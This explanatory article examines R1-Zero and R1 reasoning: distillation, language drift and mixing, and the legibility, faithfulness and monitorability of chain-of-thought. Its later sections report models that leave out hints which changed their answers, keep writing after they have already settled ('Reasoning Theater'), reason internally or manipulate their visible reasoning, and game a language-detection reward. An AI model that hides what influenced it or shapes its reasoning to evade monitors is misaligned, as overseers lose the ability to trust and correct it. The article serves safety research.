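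Imitation trains a model on every token of R1's reasoning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first produce such reasoning by chance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-weight base model initially reasoned soundly too rarely for reinforcement learning to work well, though they did not measure how often it did.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they plotted, unlike the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems, once by fine-tuning on solutions and once with reinforcement learning. On all six tests, fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva,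 the reinforcement learning version solved more problems than the fine-tuned version with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but fewer with 256 attempts (55.2% to 66.9%).

Reinforcement learning has taken this base model higher than DeepSeek's 47.0%. Wu and colleagues measured 51.3% on AIME 2024 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with a different recipe. That is still 21 points below the distilled model, so a model of this size gained more from distillation than from discovering reasoning through reinforcement learning.

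R1's reasoning came partly from reinforcement learning on a base model with 671 billion weights, so the smaller model was copying reasoning that a larger one had worked out at least partly by trial and error. DeepSeek's researchers therefore recommend distillation as the cheaper way to improve small models, but expect that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The smaller model scored about seven points below R1 on AIME 2024.

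## Why does the model still reason in human language?

R1-Zero still reasons in human language mainly because it started from a model that wrote little else, and then learned only from its own answers. Its reward did not depend on whether a person could read the reasoning, so nonsense followed by the correct answer would have earned full marks if the tags were right.

### Learning only from its own text

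R1-Zero could have developed a private code during reinforcement learning only if it had written in the code by chance and reached correct answers with it more often than with ordinary reasoning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how closely "on-policy" training, which uses a model's own current output, keeps the model to its starting point. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned on-policy, through GRPO, and others through fine-tuning on example answers. The GRPO copies learned the new task with almost no loss on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned copies reached the same level only by getting worse at other things. The researchers left out the KL penalty, so it can't explain why the GRPO copies kept their old abilities.

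To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used text from elsewhere. One method in each pair also made wrong answers less likely. The methods that used the model's own answers changed the model less for the same accuracy, whether or not they penalised wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the effect to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. It also found that sampling answers once from the starting model was not enough, but generating new ones for each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting.

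Shenfeld and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They measure the distance between two models with the KL divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

where p(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y, and q(y) is the new model's. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in English 30% of the time, correctly in Chinese 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training simply removes the wrong answers, the model will write English 75% of the time and Chinese 25%. Its distance from the original is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, and no other model that is always right is closer. A model that always gives the right answer in Chinese is 2.30 away. One that always uses a private code, to which the original gave a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, is 115 away.

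Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward provably ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. By this argument, if a model can solve a problem in English, there is no reason to expect training to replace the English with a private code.

R1-Zero moved much further than this ideal. Removing wrong answers would leave the right answers to each question unchanged, but R1-Zero's right answers to MATH problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. The model uses the same weights for every question, and the base model failed many of the hard ones, so training probably had to change how the model worked in general. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models.

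Human language is probably useful to the model as well. The network learned arithmetic and algebra from human text, so a familiar line such as "2x = 8, so x =" helps it produce the next step. An invented notation would not help in this way, at least at first. But how strongly this keeps the model reasoning in human language depends on the base model. In the zero-RL experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-7B, a weaker model, filled its answers with gibberish.

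### A penalty with a moving reference

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, but R1-Zero's penalty was weak. Suppose training has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was under the reference copy. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* then gives a divergence of 0.01 − log 0.01 − 1, or about 3.6. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.0036. If 4 of the 16 answers in a group are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, which is several hundred times as large as the penalty.

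The low learning rate, 0.000003, did more than the clip to keep individual updates small, because it scales every change to the weights. The clip may have done little. DeepSeek doesn't give a value for the clip's limit, ε, alongside R1-Zero's other settings, but it set ε to 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning on R1. That lets a right answer's probability grow elevenfold before the clip applies. DeepSeek found that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse.

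DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, dividing the run into 26 stretches. In each stretch, the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. If an expression doubled in frequency during every stretch, it would become about 67 million (2²⁶) times as common, and could go from one occurrence in a billion tokens to one in 15. With a fixed reference copy, the penalty would have grown as these changes added up.

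*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that DeepSeek replaced the copy to balance stability against room to explore. Replacing it let R1-Zero drift far from ordinary human writing but did not push it to do so.

### How the reward can erode readable text

GRPO reinforces every token of a right answer equally, so abbreviations, skipped steps or foreign words can spread just because they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

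*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in without directly rewarding either language. The researchers fine-tuned a model to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese, and to behave differently depending on the language. They then applied reinforcement learning on one set of questions. Afterwards, the model reasoned in Chinese more often, both on those questions and on a second set that the reward did not cover.

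Earlier systems had drifted from English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. When the researchers updated both programs during this practice, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one program fixed and trained the other on the human dialogues for one update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

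Even with these measures, the trained program was slightly worse at predicting human messages. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this might reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) measured the drift more directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. One program, the speaker, saw two cartoon scenes and described one of them so that a second program, the listener, could pick it out. Both received a reward if the listener chose correctly. The researchers then gave the speaker's messages to people, who would be right half the time by guessing:

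| Speaker's training | Success with AI listener | Success with people | Example message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% | "mike is wearing a hat" |
| Captions, then reward without a KL penalty | 82% | 62% | "it is camping camping […] camping" |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | "mike is sitting on the tent" |
| Reward only, from random weights | 98% | 50% | Symbols with no English meaning |

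The speaker that started from random weights is the closest of these examples to a blank slate. It communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but it produced no human language and people could not understand it at all. The KL penalty kept another speaker's grammar close to normal, but people still understood that speaker less well than one trained only on captions.

Grammatical English can also acquire a private meaning. In another version of the experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. It once sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the listener picked the right one. The sentence had apparently gained some extra meaning for the two programs, perhaps the colour of the hat. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It is the hardest kind of drift to detect because the sentence looks normal.

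R1-Zero had no separate partner, but it was in effect both speaker and listener, because each token it wrote became input for the tokens that followed. The verifier checked only the result, so the reasoning had to be useful to the network itself but did not have to be useful to a person.

ZeroHero, the 2026 project that trained small agents from random weights, provides a more recent comparison. After the agents had imitated a larger model, Sorokin and colleagues trained some with ordinary PPO. For others, they added a KL penalty on the language, tied to a frozen copy of the agent, and periodic lessons from the larger model's answers. They then gave three versions of the agent for the survival game Crafter the same 64 prompts:

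| Version | Game steps in reinforcement learning | Answers that repeated the action marker | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 0 | 0% | 0.61% |
| Ordinary PPO | 29.4 million | 71.9% | 19.9% |
| PPO with frozen reference and lessons | 15.9 million | 3.1% | 0.51% |

The action marker introduces the agent's move, so a normal answer contains it once. The agent trained with ordinary PPO wrote much more repetitive text, but it played better than the larger model it had imitated.

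The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen reference, because the third agent also received the lessons and had about half as much reinforcement learning. The test measures only repetition, and Sorokin and colleagues say they have not measured the quality of the language. At equal amounts of training, the added supervision raised success in the simulated shop from 50.0% to 67.2%, but lowered it from 93.3% to 83.3% in a household task where the agent has to ask questions.

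### What happened to R1-Zero's text

R1-Zero did not lose its language in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* reports milder problems: the model's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. After the reasoning, R1-Zero typically gave only the final answer, with no explanation for the reader.

DeepSeek's researchers think R1-Zero mixes languages because its base model was trained mostly on English and Chinese text. If they're right, even the mixing was largely inherited. But while that training made both languages available to the model, it doesn't explain why the model would switch between them in the middle of a solution.

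In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training that causes the switching. They gave several models MATH-500 in Chinese and in English, and ignored formulas when counting switches. The results for the Chinese version were:

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
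| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the chat model | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |

R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language. Li and colleagues note that this contradicts DeepSeek's account and suggest that their sampling method may be responsible. They always took the model's most probable next token, which would hide switches that R1-Zero makes only occasionally. The share of text in the other language, shown in the last column, fits DeepSeek's account better. It was about twice as large for R1-Zero as for R1, so R1-Zero switched less often but for longer.

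Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the critical stage in producing language mixing. R1-Zero doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it went through only that stage and mixed languages less than its base model. The researchers disregard the base model's figures because it often rambled about irrelevant things. They also call their conclusion preliminary, since most of the other reasoning models had also gone through fine-tuning.

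Their better evidence comes from testing successive copies of a small model on English problems as it trained. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was distilled from R1. Over 1,800 steps of GRPO, the share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At the start, mixed answers scored higher on average than single-language ones (0.44 against 0.28), so GRPO would have favoured them. By step 1,200, single-language answers scored slightly higher, yet mixing continued to spread. Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably sampled only 64 answers per copy, so only nine would have been in a single language at that step.

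ARC Prize, by contrast, found "little to no evidence of incoherence" when it tested R1-Zero on its puzzles. This is compatible with DeepSeek's complaint if ARC Prize wrote its prompts in English, because Li and colleagues found no language switching when they gave R1-Zero English problems. A user writing in Chinese could have had a much worse experience.

ARC Prize inferred that R1-Zero's training can create its own "domain specific language" out of tokens. The speaker that started from random weights shows that a reward can, in principle, produce such a language. But coherent answers to puzzles suggest, if anything, that R1-Zero had not developed one.

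### Does mixing languages help?

Language mixing could spread because it makes reasoning more accurate, or because it happens to accompany right answers. Li and colleagues tested this by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in its answers to Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. But it did better on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination when restricted to Chinese.

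Some switches between languages have an obvious use. The model wrote "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". On hard problems, it sometimes changed language completely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

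The researchers also forced or blocked individual language switches in answers to the entrance examination questions and compared the results. Switching made no difference to the answer in 76% of the 2,670 cases, helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. The 5.6-point loss may overstate the benefit of mixing languages, because blocking words can itself disrupt a model that normally uses them.

Pretraining text strongly influences which language a model reasons in. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mix languages most when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, and that they mix more on harder tasks. When asked a hard question in another language, a model apparently falls back on the languages in which it has seen the most worked reasoning.

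### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek restored readable reasoning in two ways, through R1's fine-tuning examples and through an extra reward.

Many of R1's first fine-tuning examples were R1-Zero answers that annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style. Automatic filters removed answers with repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek also had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, translate the reasoning into the language of the question and add a clear solution after it.

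The rewriting also changed the voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek's researchers admit that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. They say the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. R1's resemblance to a person thinking aloud is therefore partly a product decision, and is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

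The researchers also suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", but they don't test this. If they are right, translating and rewriting the reasoning could have removed something useful.

The extra reward, which DeepSeek introduced in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, is the share of words in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

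An English answer with 40 Chinese words out of 1,000 gets a language consistency reward of 0.96. DeepSeek adds this to the accuracy reward, so a right answer with some Chinese mixed in still scores far higher than a wrong answer entirely in English.

GRPO can nevertheless turn a small difference in language into a strong training signal. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, 8 are entirely in English, and 8 are 98% English. The average language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the all-English answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. These are the same values that right and wrong answers get when half the group is right. On easy questions, language consistency can therefore become what the model mainly learns.

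A model can switch languages occasionally and still earn nearly all of the language-consistency reward. In tests by Li and colleagues, R1 switched languages on more than a quarter of Chinese problems, but only about 0.4% of its text was in the other language, which corresponds to a reward of roughly 0.996.

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that had learned from R1's examples:

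| | Without the language reward | With the language reward |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Declined steadily during training | Remained stable |
| Mathematics (AIME) | – | About the same as without it |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | – | Slightly worse than without it |

The experiment suggests that inherited languages only partly explain the mixing. This model had already learned from cleaned-up reasoning, yet its language consistency still declined once the reward depended only on results. But the decline was limited. DeepSeek's chart of consistency runs from 86% to 100%, so most words apparently stayed in the right language.

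The small loss in coding suggests that making reasoning readable lowers performance, but the result comes from one small distilled model and may not apply to R1. Other researchers have found larger losses. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to reason in the language of the question raised consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% on a multilingual mathematics test, while accuracy dropped by 11.3%. The paper's training method, which combines a consistency reward with hints in the target language, largely avoided this trade-off. The loss in accuracy may therefore come partly from the method of enforcing consistency.

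A language reward can also fail without anyone noticing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models trained with an automatic detector that passed or failed each answer for language. The models learned to include just enough of the target language to pass, while doing much of the reasoning in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's reward is harder to exploit this way because every word outside the target language lowers it. But it depends only on which language the words belong to, so a model could satisfy it with nonsensical text.

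After the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, which included the language reward, the outputs were still sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek filtered out mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks before using them for the next round of fine-tuning. For general questions, it also specified short paragraphs, a conversational tone and reasoning that starts with what the user needs.

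### Which human priors survived

The human priors in R1-Zero's text fared differently depending on whether they helped it reach right answers:

| Human prior | In R1-Zero | DeepSeek's changes for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese vocabulary and grammar | Persisted | None needed |
| Mathematical notation | Persisted | Tidier formatting in the final solution |
| General knowledge | Persisted, with similar exam scores before and after | Further general examples |
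| Phrases for reconsidering, such as "wait" | Persisted and became more common | Preference for examples with reflection and checking |
| Keeping to one language | Bent, with some mixing of Chinese and English | Put back through translation, filters and a reward |
| Explaining the solution to a reader | Bent, with often only the answer after the reasoning | Put back through solutions written by DeepSeek-V3 |
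| Following detailed instructions | Bent, with a 12-point drop on IF-Eval | Further general examples and rewards based on preferences |
| A conversational first-person voice | Mostly absent, with "we" or no first person | Put in by human annotators and a language model |

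## Can a reader rely on what the model writes?

People can usually follow the reasoning that a model such as R1 writes, but they can't assume that it reflects what produced the answer. The first property is called legibility and the second is called faithfulness, and both are matters of degree.

A text can be legible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a physics question comes with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model picks C because of the remark, then writes a clear derivation that ends in C and never mentions the professor. The derivation is legible but unfaithful. Now suppose another model solves x² − 7x + 12 = 0 and writes only "s7 p12 > 3,4 ok". If it solved the equation by looking for two numbers with a sum of 7 and a product of 12, the text is faithful, but few readers would understand it.

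Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies how legible a model's reasoning is to weaker models, because small models now monitor larger ones and learn from their reasoning.

Researchers use a third term, monitorability, for how well an observer can detect or predict a model's behaviour, for example from its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor, with separate limits at each link. A monitor can fail even if everything the model writes is true, because the model may have left out a fact the monitor needed.

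### What an inherited vocabulary gives the reader

R1-Zero learned its words from people who used them to inform each other, so a reader can understand them. By contrast, in the picture-describing experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the partner understood the speaker that started from random weights almost perfectly, but people could only guess what it meant.

There is also reason to expect the model to use what it writes to reach its answer. A language model of R1's kind performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more successive steps than that computation allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In a long multiplication, for instance, a mistake in a written partial product will usually carry through to the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) likewise describes the chain of thought as a place for serial computation,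 which lets a monitor see some of the reasoning before the model acts.

This argument doesn't apply to easy problems. For simple sums, DeepSeek had its chat model write reasoning for R1's training examples. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes a sample for the question "How much is 5+4?" The sample reasoning is that the two numbers need to be added, and that starting at 5 and adding 4 gives 9. A model of that size could almost certainly have given the answer without writing this out. Such examples teach R1 to write text that looks like reasoning, whether or not it needs to reason to get the answer.

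A model that writes a phrase it learned from people may not be doing what a person would mean by it. Another of R1's training examples, about the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots, says "Let me visualize it" and then treats each term as the longest side of a right-angled triangle. A person who writes this is probably picturing a triangle. R1 may represent geometry internally in some way, but the phrase is poor evidence of that, because R1 learned to write it from examples like this one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that when R1 was asked to draw objects with text characters and to reason about physical situations, it relied heavily on symbols and mathematics, even where a person would use intuition.

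DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid first-person style may invite unwarranted trust. DeepSeek chose a conversational style for the training examples, so "Hmm, okay" isn't necessarily a sign of honest hesitation, though a reader may take it for one. Readers can check the triangle argument line by line, but they have no way to check the "hmm". R1-Zero's plainer text has fewer such cues, so readers may be less likely to mistake its style for evidence of thinking.

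The amount of text can mislead in the same way. *Thoughtology* tested R1 on "garden-path" sentences, which tempt people into a wrong first reading. R1 wrote more about the sentences that people find harder, much as people take longer to read them. But it also wrote long, looping reasoning about simple sentences included for comparison. *Thoughtology* also reports that limiting R1's tokens could cut costs considerably with little loss of performance, so some of the text is evidently unnecessary.

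Kou and colleagues cite research with mixed results on whether self-checking text matters. When models reconsider after reaching an answer, they mostly confirm it, and many written steps seem to contribute little to the answer. But turning points in the text tend to coincide with changes inside the network. Researchers detect these changes with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes another experiment with probes, called "Reasoning Theater", in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding.

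### How legible are reasoning models?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models and reported that reinforcement learning often makes reasoning hard to read. For R1, Jose sampled three answers to each of 100 PhD-level science questions, with the answer options removed to make them harder. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its reasoning was complete gibberish.

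That result has not held up well. R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model on their own servers, and a faulty set-up can change what it writes. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different hosting company:

| | Jose's run, hosted by Targon | Repeat, hosted by Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning that scored 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
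| Reasoning that scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. In the original run, 42 of the 60 answers with the least legible reasoning were wrong. On the questions that had produced the worst text, the error rate was 78% in the original run and 48% in the repeat. The gibberish therefore probably came from a faulty deployment rather than from R1's training. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so neither run can be checked against an official version, but it would be odd if the repeat had used the faulty copy and still got more answers right.

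Jose found the criticism convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. Jose also passed on other feedback that GPT-4o had given some legible reasoning a bad score because it was hard to follow.

The evidence is mixed on whether illegible passages help a model. In one of Jose's tests, accuracy fell by 53% when the model had to use only the legible parts of its reasoning. This suggests that the illegible parts were useful, though cutting out text may also disrupt the model. In another test, Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. More legible reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others.

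nostalgebraist argues only that R1's gibberish was worse than the legible reasoning it could have written, not that it was worse than writing nothing. Jose replies that text would still be a concern if a model could use it better than a monitor could read it. That is a fair point, but the R1 results no longer provide much evidence that it happens.

The best-known example of odd reasoning in a commercial model comes from OpenAI's o3. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that o3 had developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent during reinforcement learning. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about such text, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." Every word is English, so o3 kept its inherited vocabulary, but the reader can no longer connect those words to their usual meanings.

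The commenter thinks o3 drifted into this style because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. Repeating a word is inefficient, so the style is less likely to be a useful code. Another contributor compares such text to illegible personal notes. If that comparison is right, the terms have stable meanings that somebody could work out, but text produced by drift might have no hidden meaning to find.

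Reinforcement learning can spread both useful abbreviations and meaningless words, so the terms' growing frequency doesn't show which they are. Researchers could test this by replacing the terms with neutral words and measuring whether accuracy falls. Outsiders can't do this with o3, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

### Do models disclose what influenced their answers?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a common version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B, and calculate

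disclosure rate = switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. Its disclosure rate is 25%. But some of these switches may have happened by chance. If the model changes its answer on 100 questions when asked twice without a hint, and there are three other options, about 33 of those changes will land on the hinted one. Excluding those 33 raises the rate to 50 in 167, or about 30%.

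Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. When a professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, R1 described the influence 59% of the time and the chat model 7%. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the difference must come from later training or from the longer reasoning it produced. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also tests whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers, cautions that the comparison was narrow because it covered only suggestions of this kind on one set of exam questions.

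Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a less encouraging result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers, with disclosure rates as low as 25%. During reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, disclosure rose at first and then levelled off well short of 100%. When training made a model rely on hints more often, the model did not become more likely to mention them.

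This is roughly what one would expect from the reward, since an answer earns the same score whether or not the reasoning acknowledges a hint. More careful reasoning may mention more of the prompt, which could explain the early rise, but nothing in the reward encourages further disclosure.

Human writing may also contribute to the model's failure to mention hints. Published solutions rarely contain sentences such as "I looked at the answer key first and worked backwards," so a model that learned to write solutions from them could have learned to leave this out too. The omission would then be another inherited habit, though these experiments don't test where it comes from.

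*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to treating every omission as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. A model might notice the professor's opinion, look harder at option B, find a good argument for it and write down only the argument. The account would be incomplete, but the argument could still have helped produce the answer. A search for the word "professor" can also count an account as faithful when it isn't, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. The paper's experiments use small chat models with three to eight billion weights, so they don't show how often this happens in reasoning models.

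Even if the argument was sincere, though, the omission matters to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, because they would check the argument more carefully if they knew about the hint.

Hints are also a hard test, because a model can use one with almost no reasoning. It can copy option B from the prompt without writing any steps. Low disclosure rates are therefore better evidence about influences that act in one step, such as flattery or a leaked answer, than about work that a model can only do in writing. They don't mean that 75% of the steps in a long proof are false.

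R1 does sometimes reveal a conflict. *Thoughtology* tested it on passages that contradicted what it had learned in training. R1 noted the contradiction in its reasoning and then usually went along with the passage. Someone who read only the answer might not learn that it was doubtful, though the reasoning would show it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* studies this difference between reasoning and answer by sorting cases into four groups, according to whether the hint appears in only the reasoning, only the answer, both or neither. R1's training gives some reason to expect a difference. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the solutions for R1's first fine-tuning examples, DeepSeek told it to add no new steps and to avoid the phrase "thought process". DeepSeek also asked for key steps and clean, concise text, so doubts and dead ends would tend to disappear from the solutions.

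### Reasoning without written steps

Models can also do some reasoning without writing anything, and the better they are at this, the less a reader learns about their reasoning from the text.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most of the reasoning models it tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made them noticeably harder to monitor. Monitoring a model's reasoning could also be far more effective than monitoring only its actions.

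By November 2026, the company was more pessimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two things. One is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and the other is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Both make monitoring less dependable. The first improves as a base model's perplexity falls:

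perplexity = exp(L / T)

Here L is the pretraining loss on a text and T is the number of tokens in it. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every actual next token a probability of 50%, and 1.25 if it gives each of them 80%.

One plausible explanation is that human writing often skips steps, and a model predicts the next line better if it can work out the missing steps internally. Pretraining on human text gives the model a language that people can read, but it may also train the model to work out some steps without writing them down.

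OpenAI's researchers also found that some changes to a network's architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing out steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect models to get harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

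In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought. This is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, so lower perplexity may partly reflect size or newer training methods. draganover calls on developers to publish their models' perplexity and their reasoning scores without a chain of thought.

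The issue had become public in September, when safety researchers said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 position paper asking developers to report such changes.

A day later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes. Models are getting better at reasoning without words. They are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

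In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also find that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

R1-Zero is older and weaker, and these findings don't transfer to it directly. Its answers grew much longer as reinforcement learning improved its performance, so it probably depended more on its written steps than the models of late 2026 do, though longer answers alone don't prove that.

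### Studying a system that writes nothing

AlphaZero outputs a move and a forecast of the game's result, without any text to explain them. A reader therefore can't be misled by a false explanation, but has to look inside the network to learn anything about why it chose a move.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues searched the network for concepts that people use, such as the balance of material or the safety of the king. They took many of these from the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish, which gives each concept a number for any position. They then recorded the activations *z*, the numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produces for the same position, and fitted a probe:

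estimated concept = w · z + b

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in *w*, then adds up the results and a constant *b*. If this simple sum predicts the concept on positions the researchers did not use for fitting, the layer contains the information in an accessible form. They repeated the test for different layers and for copies of the network from different points in training, which showed where and when each concept appeared.

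The probes could predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. But a probe can detect only the concepts researchers think to test for. Finding a concept such as king safety also doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves, just as the words "let me check" in a model's output don't show that the model checked anything.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. For each pair, they compared the activations along the preferred line, z⁺, with those along the rejected line, z⁻, and looked for a direction *v* such that

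v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

They kept *v* as simple as possible, with few nonzero numbers. In a toy example, the activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) on the preferred line and (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) separates them because 0.9 is greater than 0.1. If the same direction also separates many other pairs, it may represent something AlphaZero uses to choose between lines.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept the concept only if it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games described it better than activations from human games.

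Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four did better. With only four players, practice at this unusual kind of puzzle could explain some of the improvement. Still, the study is good evidence that a system trained without human examples can learn something about chess that experts don't know, and that some of it can be taught to them.

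It also shows how much work this takes. The researchers needed access to the network, a way to generate rejected lines, a student model and some of the world's best players. The concepts had no existing names, so the grandmasters learned them from examples. By contrast, a person reading R1-Zero's solution to a geometry problem needs only some knowledge of geometry.

### Should developers keep reasoning in human language?

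*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that Pachocki co-wrote, argues that AI systems that think in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check their reasoning for an intent to misbehave. It accepts that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

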